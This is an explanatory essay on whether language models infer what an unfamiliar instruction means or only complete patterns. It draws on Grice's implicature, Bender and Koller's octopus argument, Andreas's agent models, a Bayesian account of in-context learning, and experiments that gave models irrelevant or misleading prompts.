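# Do language models work out what an unfamiliar instruction means, or only complete a pattern?

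## What a zero-shot answer is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program trained on enormous quantities of writing to continue text. People use it by typing a request, called a prompt, and reading what the program adds. Some prompts include a few worked examples of the task. A zero-shot answer is a response to a prompt that gives the instruction without any examples. Current models give good zero-shot answers to a very wide range of instructions, including some that, as far as anyone can tell, never appeared in their training. Researchers disagree about whether the model works out what such an instruction means or only completes a pattern.

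When asked to "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences," InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). The answer is good, but it doesn't by itself show which of two explanations is right. One is that the model worked out that the person asking wanted to give a small child some idea of what happened, and chose its words and facts to do that. The other is that the training text held many passages in which a request to explain something to a child comes before short, plain sentences, along with many simple accounts of the Moon landing, and the model produced a continuation that resembled both.

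A failure on the same prompt gives the second explanation some support. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), prints the output of an earlier OpenAI model: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as a reply, but quite likely as the next line of a web page that lists things to explain to children. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, likewise told Axios that the older model GPT-3 guessed how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage".

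### How a language model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "so long and thanks for", in Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until it generates a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer with tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on is therefore a product:

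P(answer | instruction) = P(a₁ | instruction) × P(a₂ | instruction, a₁) × P(a₃ | instruction, a₁, a₂) × …

No term in this formula stands for the speaker's goal. If the goal affects the answer, it must do so through the calculation that produces the probabilities. In that calculation, the network replaces each token with a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 of them, and transforms the lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. To find out whether a model represents something, such as a part of speech or a speaker's goal, researchers look for it in the hidden states.

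A language model is first trained to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model can often answer questions because, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, answers are "high-probability continuations of questions". The web has many question lists and pages about Darwin, so "Charles" is a likely token after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. GPT-3 was a base model, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes its failures partly to its being trained to predict internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

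Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it is trained to predict only the response, with the instruction as context. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. All training after pretraining is called post-training. OpenAI used both methods to train InstructGPT. Because this took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, any ability to infer what a speaker wants comes mostly from predicting text in pretraining, and post-training makes that ability visible in the model's answers.

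### How the question arose

The idea that prediction might teach a model to carry out tasks is older than InstructGPT. In 2019 the researchers who built GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary text, because doing so helps to predict the text. In the same passage, quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, they explain that they made their training corpus as large and varied as possible to collect such demonstrations, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation.

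Tests with explicit instructions cast doubt on this speculation. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave GPT-2 the kind of instructions that workers receive on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. One set came from a dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker has to write one caption that is definitely true ("There are animals outdoors"), one that might be true (some puppies are chasing a stick) and one that is definitely false (the pets are on a couch). GPT-2 managed this in 0.4% of attempts. Efrat and Levy then tried easier tasks. The model was right 9% of the time when asked to list all the nouns in a sentence, and 2% of the time when asked to write the nth word of a sentence. A program that always wrote "the" would have scored 6.4% on the nth-word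 task.

Efrat and Levy scored the model generously, accepting correct answers followed by irrelevant text and reporting, for each task, whichever method of picking tokens worked best. The model's errors are more informative than its scores. In 46% of its attempts at the nth-word task, it repeated the sentence or the instruction, and in 19% of its attempts at the caption task, it wrote more instructions. Another task was to write questions, with "why" questions and most "how" questions forbidden, and 49% of the outputs contained at least one forbidden question. A program that treats an instruction as the opening of a document and continues it would make mistakes like these. Still, GPT-2 was small even for 2020, and Efrat and Levy were waiting for access to GPT-3. They left open whether a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, would do better, and whether text alone could ever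 be enough, which philosophers and linguists have long disagreed about.

Training on instructions helped a great deal. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten turned the task around, for example by asking for a film review where the original task was to classify one. They tuned the model on these instructions and named the result FLAN. To make the test fair, they counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included no dataset from its cluster. To test natural language inference, they removed every dataset of that type and the paraphrase datasets as well, because deciding whether two sentences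 mean the same is so similar to deciding whether one follows from the other. Each held-out cluster required its own tuned model.

With the best-performing wording for each dataset, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. The two have different base models, so comparing FLAN with its own untuned base model shows the effect of tuning more clearly. Tuning helped on most datasets in that comparison too. It helped much less on seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, where FLAN beat its base model on only three. Most of these tests give the model a passage to finish, and Wei and colleagues point out that an instruction is largely redundant in such tests because a base model already finishes text.

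InstructGPT followed in January 2022. OpenAI used prompts submitted by its customers instead of academic datasets. Hired workers wrote example answers to these prompts and ranked the outputs of several models. People who compared outputs preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, concluded that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

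After that the argument moved from whether models can follow instructions to how they do it. The argument about reasoning has moved the same way. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found nobody who denied that reasoning models produce accurate and significant results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI held that such a model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning, proposed that it does "approximate retrieval" from the training text, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the difference matters because people can trust a right answer further if the model reached it for the right reason. This applies to instructions too, since a model that matches familiar requests will serve people well only until someone uses familiar words to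 ask for something unusual.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Only an unfamiliar instruction can separate the two explanations, and an instruction can be unfamiliar in several ways. Its wording may be new while the task is old, as when someone asks for an account of the Moon landing "in words my first-grader knows". The type of task may be new, as FLAN's held-out clusters were meant to be. Or the instruction may combine familiar parts in a new way. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a test of instruction following, which asks for an essay on aluminium cans with more than 30 sentences and the words "waste", "material" and "meal". Many people have asked for essays on aluminium cans or set a minimum number of sentences, but few have made this combined request.

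New wording is the weakest of these tests, since a model can pass it by treating near-synonyms alike. A new type of task seems a much stronger test, but a task is new only relative to some body of text. FLAN's tuning contained no natural language inference, but its base model was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia. Text of that sort includes logic exercises, reading tests and arguments over whether a conclusion follows. Some web pages even explain the task, and Efrat and Levy's paper prints the full directions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that individual test examples may have been in the pretraining text, but report an analysis that found no sign that such overlap substantially affected the results. This is reassuring about copied examples, but it does little to rule out that the model learned the task itself from thousands of differently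 worded instances. FLAN therefore shows that a model can apply what it learned from some kinds of instruction to others, but not that the model was meeting the held-out task for the first time.

### What is said and what is meant

Even a wholly new instruction tests only half of the question if its literal words contain everything the speaker wants. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how what a speaker means can differ from what the words literally say. In the best-known example from Grice (1975), *Logic and Conversation*, a man standing beside a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has said only that the garage exists, but he has also conveyed that it is, or may well be, open and has petrol to sell. Grice called something conveyed in this way an implicature.

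The driver can work out the implicature from the passer-by's remark. The passer-by seems to be cooperating, and his remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage might be open. He can expect the driver to see this and has done nothing to stop him from thinking it, so the driver can conclude that he means the garage might be open. The driver relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, on the assumption that speakers try to be relevant, truthful and suitably informative, and on context and shared background knowledge. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction. In this case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) suggests adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

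This rests on a distinction between two kinds of meaning. Sentence meaning is what the words mean in general. Speaker meaning is what a particular person means by them on a particular occasion, which Grice thought depends entirely on what that person intends. For example, if the stranded driver tells an assistant to find the nearest garage and it gives him the address of one that closed an hour ago, it has done what he said, but he is still stranded. The speaker's intent, meaning whatever the person wants to achieve by giving the instruction, can go beyond speaker meaning to include purposes he never meant to communicate.

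Two details of Grice's account complicate its use as a test for machines. First, Grice required that a hearer be able to work out an implicature by argument, but allowed that hearers may grasp it intuitively. People seldom go through the steps, so a model can't fail the test merely for skipping them. Second, some indirect requests are so common that a hearer could respond correctly from memory. "Could you close the door?" is literally a question about ability, but people regularly use it as a request. Success with such stock phrases is poor evidence of inference, in a model or in a person.

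### Three questions

"Did it infer, or did it match a pattern?" is hard to test because "pattern" can mean anything from "glass" and "break" tending to occur together to something as abstract as "people who name a child as the audience want short words and no physics". A model that had learned enough patterns of the abstract kind would be hard to tell apart from one that infers goals. Pattern matching also doesn't clearly separate machines from people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios about everyday cause and effect. Both groups judged correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on. Both did badly when the soup was on the table and was more likely to get colder. Narrower questions are needed, and experiments can test three of them.

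An experimenter can test whether the content of an instruction controls the answer by keeping the input fixed and changing what the instruction asks for. If the model infers the speaker's goal, its answer should change when the request changes but not when only the phrasing does. If it completes shallow patterns, it should tend to do whichever task usually accompanies the input, even when the instruction is irrelevant or absent. However, a model that completes abstract patterns would also pass this test, as would a pocket calculator, which responds to what the user types without inferring the user's goal.

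One question is whether the model recovers goals that the speaker left unsaid. This can be tested by keeping the words the same and varying the circumstances. If the model infers what the speaker wants, its answer should follow the circumstances, even odd ones, and a remark that cancels the implied goal should undo the effect. If it only completes a pattern, it should do well wherever the customary reading is correct, but drift back to that reading when the speaker wants something else. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) examines the boundary between what a speaker literally says and what the context suggests. Two of the three models tested showed some sensitivity to this boundary in their confidence scores.

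Behaviour alone cannot show whether an internal representation of the speaker's goal causes the answer, since a big enough store of remembered cases could imitate almost any behaviour. Researchers have to find the goal in the model's hidden states, check that it stays recognisable when the wording changes, and then alter it. On the inference account, the answer should change to suit the altered goal. On the pattern account, whatever they find should follow the wording, or altering it should make no difference. The last result is a real possibility because a network can contain information that its output does not use. Studdiford and Lupyan found both abstract and content-specific representations in the models they examined, but the content-specific ones mainly produced the human-like answers. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) similarly reports that models represent a speaker's intent more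 reliably than they act on it.

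## Does predicting text require inferring what its writer wants?

A base model learns only from text. Some researchers conclude that no amount of text could teach it to work out what a speaker wants. Others argue that because people write for reasons, a program that predicts their writing well enough must infer those reasons.

### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the sceptical argument its standard form. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call anything observable about language its form: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth. Meaning, on their definition, links form to something outside language. They write it as a relation:

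M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from e. As in Grice's account, the listener does this by combining the general meaning of the words with the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments,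 the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear chases A, she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't connect her words to bears or sticks, so it has no useful reply. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it nearly the same plea.

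Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. They imagine a developer who trains a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asks the model to run one. They agree that this is unfair because the text of a program doesn't include what happens when a computer executes it, which is what they want to show.

A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase became the slogan of the sceptical view. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes and disagrees with a later book by Bender and Hanna, which says such systems manipulate form "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". People now often use "stochastic parrots" for a stronger claim, which Zimmerman, Beauregard and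 colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, define as the view that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. The octopus argument is instead about what a model could learn, and it allows that a model might produce convincing text for a long time without learning what the words mean. The strong parrot claim is about behaviour, so an experiment can refute it, and Zimmerman and colleagues report that their experiment with invented languages does so.

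### How well the premises hold

The octopus argument has three premises: meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, a language model's training data contains only expressions, and expressions alone carry too little information to reconstruct that relation.

Some critics object to defining meaning in terms of intent. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if understanding requires intents, a system that handles only forms fails by definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) also warns against such strict definitions, partly because intent is a matter of interpretation and is hard to formalize. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys several other philosophical theories of meaning. According to some, a name refers to a thing because a chain of use leads back to the occasion when somebody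 named it. If so, a model trained on human text may inherit that chain. According to others, a word's meaning is its role in a network of related concepts, which suits words like "justice" that have no obvious object to refer to. Text provides rich evidence of such roles.

These replies may show that a model's words have meaning, but they don't help much here, because whether a model works out what a speaker wants is a question about the speaker's intent. A model could refer to the Moon without working out why someone asked about it.

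The claim that training data contains only form is more vulnerable, and Bender and Koller limit it themselves. They exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension datasets, because those datasets specify how one piece of text relates to another. The same reasoning exempts InstructGPT, which also learned from people's answers and rankings. Millière and Buckner mention a related proposal that post-training can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it favours states that lead to accurate answers. However, exempting InstructGPT protects the octopus argument only if post-training taught the model what people want. OpenAI thought post-training mostly brought out what GPT-3 had already learned from text, but if the octopus argument is right, GPT-3 should have learned little about what people want before post-training.

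Even the text on the web contains more than form, strictly defined. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output the code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. To predict the next token of a unit test, a model has to predict the expected output, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is. Conversations on the web provide similar evidence of intent when a person asks for something, gets the wrong thing and explains what they wanted.

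The remaining premise is that form carries too little information. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, deny that a model trained on strings can therefore represent only strings. People learn language from sounds, they point out, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to confuse the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object in the same way to arguments from the simplicity of the training objective. These arguments show only that a model could represent more than strings.

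Millière and Buckner describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. A simple classifier could read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. When researchers altered the internal record of one square, the model's predicted move changed to suit the altered board. The transcripts never show a board, so the model had recovered a hidden cause of the text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly that representations learned from text alone share much of their structure with representations of images and sounds. But neither finding is about goals. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT looks ahead for winning moves, and it may rely on many local rules that sometimes conflict.

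Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's replies would sooner or later go wrong, because people constantly form new intents and an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, summarises this as the claim that more complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus. Current language models count against the prediction, since they hold long, coherent conversations and can give sensible advice about bears. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, so the models are not looking up stored replies. By Bender and Koller's own reasoning, something more general must produce the apt replies, but it needn't be a grasp of what A wants. Language models learn from survival guides,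 whereas the octopus had only two people's chat, so a model may produce good advice about the bear from the words of the plea alone.

### The writer as a hidden cause of the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, agrees with Bender and Koller that training gives a model no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind, but thinks the text contains indirect evidence. Andreas uses a standard model of action, in which a person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

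(B, D) ~ p(B, D)
I ~ p(I | B, D)
U ~ p(U | I)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The training data contains only the utterances, but a good predictor gains by estimating B, D and I from the words so far. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few writers believe rutabagas are sentient, and the claim is presumably false, but to continue the text plausibly a model has to predict what else a writer who believed it would believe. Andreas claims that existing models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of B, D and I, and that these representations affect the words that follow.

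To show how this could happen, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. Red authors believe one set of statements, blue authors believe another, and muddled authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, with no record of the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with a red author, 33% with a blue author and 36% only with a muddled one, close to the equal thirds in the training data. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's hidden state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for red articles, it produced red statements 89% of the time.

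Learning to predict text can lead a network to infer who is writing and use that inference, at least in a world with three types of author. These authors have beliefs but no goals, since they only list what they think is true. Andreas cites other researchers' experiments for evidence about real models and richer states of mind. One group trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they set that neuron's value themselves, the network wrote praise or complaints depending on the value.

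Another group asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, roughly 38% of the answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, 58% were. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought the figure below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts relevant to the questions, so the models must have already had some of the true answers, and whether they used them depended on the supposed writer. These results fit Andreas's account, but they also fit the shallower explanation that a model has learned only that accurate statements tend to follow careful, academic-sounding prose.

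Training favours inferring a writer's goal only as far as this predicts the next words better than surface cues do. Andreas also points out that systems that have to discover hidden variables for themselves often learn the wrong ones, and that a network with a fixed number of layers can't carry out the open-ended search that planning programs use. The version of GPT-3 that Andreas tested could contradict what it had been told about the writer within a few sentences. Given the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", it went on to say that she always made it when the writer was a child. Andreas concludes that the experiments show narrow aspects of belief, desire and intention that are useful for specific tasks.

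Inferring a writer's goal is also different from answering the writer's request. A base model that infers the goal continues the text as that writer would. The early OpenAI model that followed a request about the Moon landing with one about gravity may have done this, by continuing a list. Instruction tuning supplies the assumption it lacked, that the request came from someone who wants an answer and the next words should come from someone else who wants to give one. The same ability to infer writers' goals could therefore produce both the bad answer and the good one, so a base model's poor answers are weaker evidence for the sceptic than they seem.

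### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, formalized the idea that a model infers a hidden cause. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although ordinary documents seldom list people this way. Xie and colleagues suggest that during pretraining the model learns to identify what kind of document it is reading, such as a short biography, because this helps it predict later sentences, and that it uses the same ability to identify the concept shared by the examples in a prompt.

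If z stands for a task that the prompt might be setting, the probability of an answer is a sum over tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(answer | prompt, z) × P(z | prompt)

The prediction combines the answers for each possible task z, weighted by P(z | prompt), the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to P(prompt | z) × P(z). The prior, P(z), is how common the task is regardless of the prompt. The likelihood, P(prompt | z), is how probable this wording would be if z were the task.

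Xie and colleagues proved that, for text generated by a certain type of random process, the weight moves onto the right concept as examples accumulate. This holds if each example adds more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format takes away. They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text.

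The theorem guarantees nothing about a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples, so the model must identify the task from the wording of the instruction. Suppose a user gives a model two captions, "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors", with an instruction that calls for yes or no. The two candidate tasks are entailment (whether the second caption follows from the first), for which the answer is yes, and paraphrase (whether the captions mean the same), for which the answer is no. In training, pairs like this usually came with the entailment task, so entailment has a prior of 0.9 and paraphrase 0.1.

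The user wants paraphrase and says so clearly. Suppose this wording has a likelihood of 0.02 under entailment and 0.30 under paraphrase. Then:

P(paraphrase | prompt) = (0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.048 = 0.625

The model will probably answer no, as the user wants. Now suppose the user words the instruction more vaguely, so that the likelihoods are 0.10 and 0.15:

P(paraphrase | prompt) = (0.1 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.105 ≈ 0.143

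The vague instruction's wording still favours paraphrase, but the model keeps doing entailment and will probably answer yes. The prior favours entailment by nine to one, so the wording has to be more than nine times as likely under paraphrase as under entailment to overturn it. The vague instruction is only one and a half times as likely under paraphrase, while the clear one is fifteen times as likely.

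A model that ignores an instruction may still be inferring the task. Its prior may favor a default task so strongly that the instruction doesn't outweigh it. The default task is the one the model performs when an instruction is missing or has no effect. An experimenter who sees only the wrong answer can't tell this from a failure to process the instruction at all. Making the wording gradually clearer would help distinguish the two, because a model that weighs the instruction against its prior should at some point switch to the instructed task.

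The account also has trouble with unfamiliar instructions, because Xie and colleagues assume that the concept behind the prompt is one of those that generated the training text. If a task has a prior probability of zero, no wording can raise it, and the model will do the nearest task it knows. Millière and Buckner describe a similar sceptical view, that models succeed when a request resembles well-covered training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. To avoid this limitation, a model would have to build new tasks out of parts of old ones.

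It isn't clear that real models follow the formula. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) surveys later studies that extend the Bayesian account, including one in which networks closely imitated an ideal Bayesian predictor. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's expected next prediction equals its present one, so that its predictions don't drift when it has learned nothing new. Even a model whose probabilities fit the formula perfectly might not calculate them by weighing tasks against each other.

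If a model does choose tasks in this way, it reasons about a person in one respect. The likelihood is the probability that someone who wanted a certain thing would use these words, so it amounts to a simple theory of what speakers say and why. Grice's stranded driver reasons in the same direction, from the remark about the garage back to what would have led the passer-by to make it. But in Xie and colleagues' proof, z is a property of a document, and the same sum would describe a program that sorts letters by topic. Nothing in the sum represents a person with knowledge, mistaken beliefs and a further purpose in asking.

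One of Andreas's examples comes closer. Someone drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber while Pat watches. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. Two outputs are only anecdotal evidence, but they changed with what Pat was likely to know, and choosing between entailment and paraphrase doesn't require inferring what someone knows.

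### When to speak of inferring intent

People who agree about what a model does can still disagree about whether to call it inferring what someone wants. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues for restraint in using such terms. He describes the models' behaviour as pattern completion, and says this mechanism may be general enough to solve reasoning problems, but with no guarantee that its steps preserve truth.

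*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the model together with the procedure for picking tokens, from its simulacra, the characters that appear in its text. On this account, it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to a dialogue system itself, but a character can appear to have them to the extent that the system plays the part convincingly. "The model worked out what she wanted" would then be a loose way of saying "the model wrote what a helper would write who had worked out what she wanted". This makes the vocabulary more precise but leaves open whether the system infers what users want. It can play such a helper convincingly for a new user with an odd request only if its calculation depends somehow on what that user wants, and experiments are still needed to test whether it does. Shanahan and colleagues also say that the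 distinction between acting and playing a part starts to look "a little moot" once a system can affect the world, for instance by sending email.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test for having beliefs and desires. In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he describes taking that stance as predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across many situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires. Millière and Buckner discuss Cappelen and Dever's similar view of language models. Cappelen and Dever argue that people rightly say that models answer questions, that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, and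 that people are therefore justified in ascribing those to models too.

One objection is that models' answers vary with the phrasing of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with their having stable beliefs. A more basic objection uses a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses intelligently by searching a giant table of all possible exchanges for a suitable reply. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the machine's behaviour very well, even though it works nothing out.

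The stance is more useful for comparing descriptions. For GPT-2, "it will continue the document" predicted the output better than "it will do what the user wants". For a current assistant given an ordinary request, the second description predicts the output far better. The interesting requests are those where the usual reading of the words and the user's goal lead to different answers.

### Whether pattern matching excludes reasoning

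Many people in this dispute assume that a system which matches patterns isn't reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues along these lines. In its account, a model given "smoke" writes "fire" because the two words often occur together as cause and effect. A model that solves a new problem is like a student who has seen many worked solutions and recognises the format. When models outperform people, that is often a sign that they have fitted too closely to common patterns.

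Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, call pattern matching a key ingredient of intelligence. In one demonstration, they took a days-old Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw, and replaced its content words with random nonsense. The post was too recent to be in any training data. OpenAI's o3 model got many details wrong, but recovered the story of someone who had bought a food, was unsure whether it was safe and had tried to look it up. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", the model's version came close to the original, except that it had beef instead of pork. This is pattern matching, but it is very different from associating "smoke" with "fire". The nonsense words had no familiar associations, so the model had to combine the structure of the sentences with what it had learned about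 shops and Dutch food.

If a pattern can be that abstract, though, calling something pattern matching may not explain anything. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, essentially everything their models did was pattern matching. A theory that fits every possible answer can't be tested until someone specifies which patterns a model uses and what it should therefore get wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan do this. In their sense, a pattern matcher responds to the whole situation, so details that ought to be irrelevant should change its answers. Replacing a city with a painting in a problem about compass directions did change the answers of both people and models.

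"Reasoning" also has stricter and looser definitions. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding view on which a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, whatever they produce. A less demanding approach is to check whether a procedure works the same way for any subject matter, as a rule of logic does, or depends on particular content, as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" does. People use both kinds of procedure. They accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. Models may use both as well. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of a general mechanism for simple logical arguments that a model's knowledge of the world can override. Models might also use procedures unlike either of the human ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We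 Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

The contrast between general and content-bound procedures also applies to instructions. A model might have learned that "to a six year old" goes with short words and no physics. Or it might have a general procedure that uses the prompt to estimate what the audience already knows, then leaves that out. Both procedures would produce the same account of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. They would produce different accounts for a retired rocket engineer who has heard no news since 1960. The engineer needs to be told that people landed on the Moon in 1969, but not how a rocket works.

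## Experiments that give the wrong instruction

The most direct test of whether an instruction controls a model's answer is to change the instruction and keep the input the same. For the captions about the running dogs and the animals outdoors, the right answer is yes if the task is inference and no if it is paraphrase. A model that answers yes under both instructions is still doing its default task, inference.

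The method only works with inputs for which the two tasks have different answers. If both captions meant the same thing, the answer would be yes for both tasks, and nobody could tell which one the model had done.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for natural language inference. Each prompt contained two passages, and the model had to answer yes or no. In one pair, the first passage reported that searches in Iraq had not yet turned up any weapons of mass destruction, and the second claimed that they had. The prompts differed in the text between the passages:

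| Kind of prompt | Example of the text between the passages |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Null | (nothing) |

Webson and Pavlick scored every answer as natural language inference, whatever the prompt asked. A model that obeyed a misleading prompt should therefore have scored badly. In a sample of 30 pairs of passages, the second followed from the first in 17, but only one pair was a paraphrase. A model that judged paraphrase instead of inference would have answered yes to that pair and no to the other 29, and been right about inference for only 14 of the 30.

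Most of these tests were not zero-shot. Webson and Pavlick trained most of the models on 4 to 256 examples written with the same prompt, and gave GPT-3, the largest model at 175 billion parameters, 16 examples to read before each question. Every model did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. GPT-3 also did about as well with misleading prompts, and did worse only with null prompts. But the examples showed what the task was, so the models could have learned it without the instruction.

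The zero-shot results are more relevant here, and they are mixed. Most models, including GPT-3, barely beat chance without examples, so their scores can't show whether they understood the instruction. The exception was T0, a family of instruction-tuned models trained on hundreds of prompts from over 60 datasets, none of them for natural language inference. The T0 model with 3 billion parameters did about as well with misleading prompts as with instructive ones. T0++, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive prompts than with any other kind. But it scored 78% when the prompt was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the passages were grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

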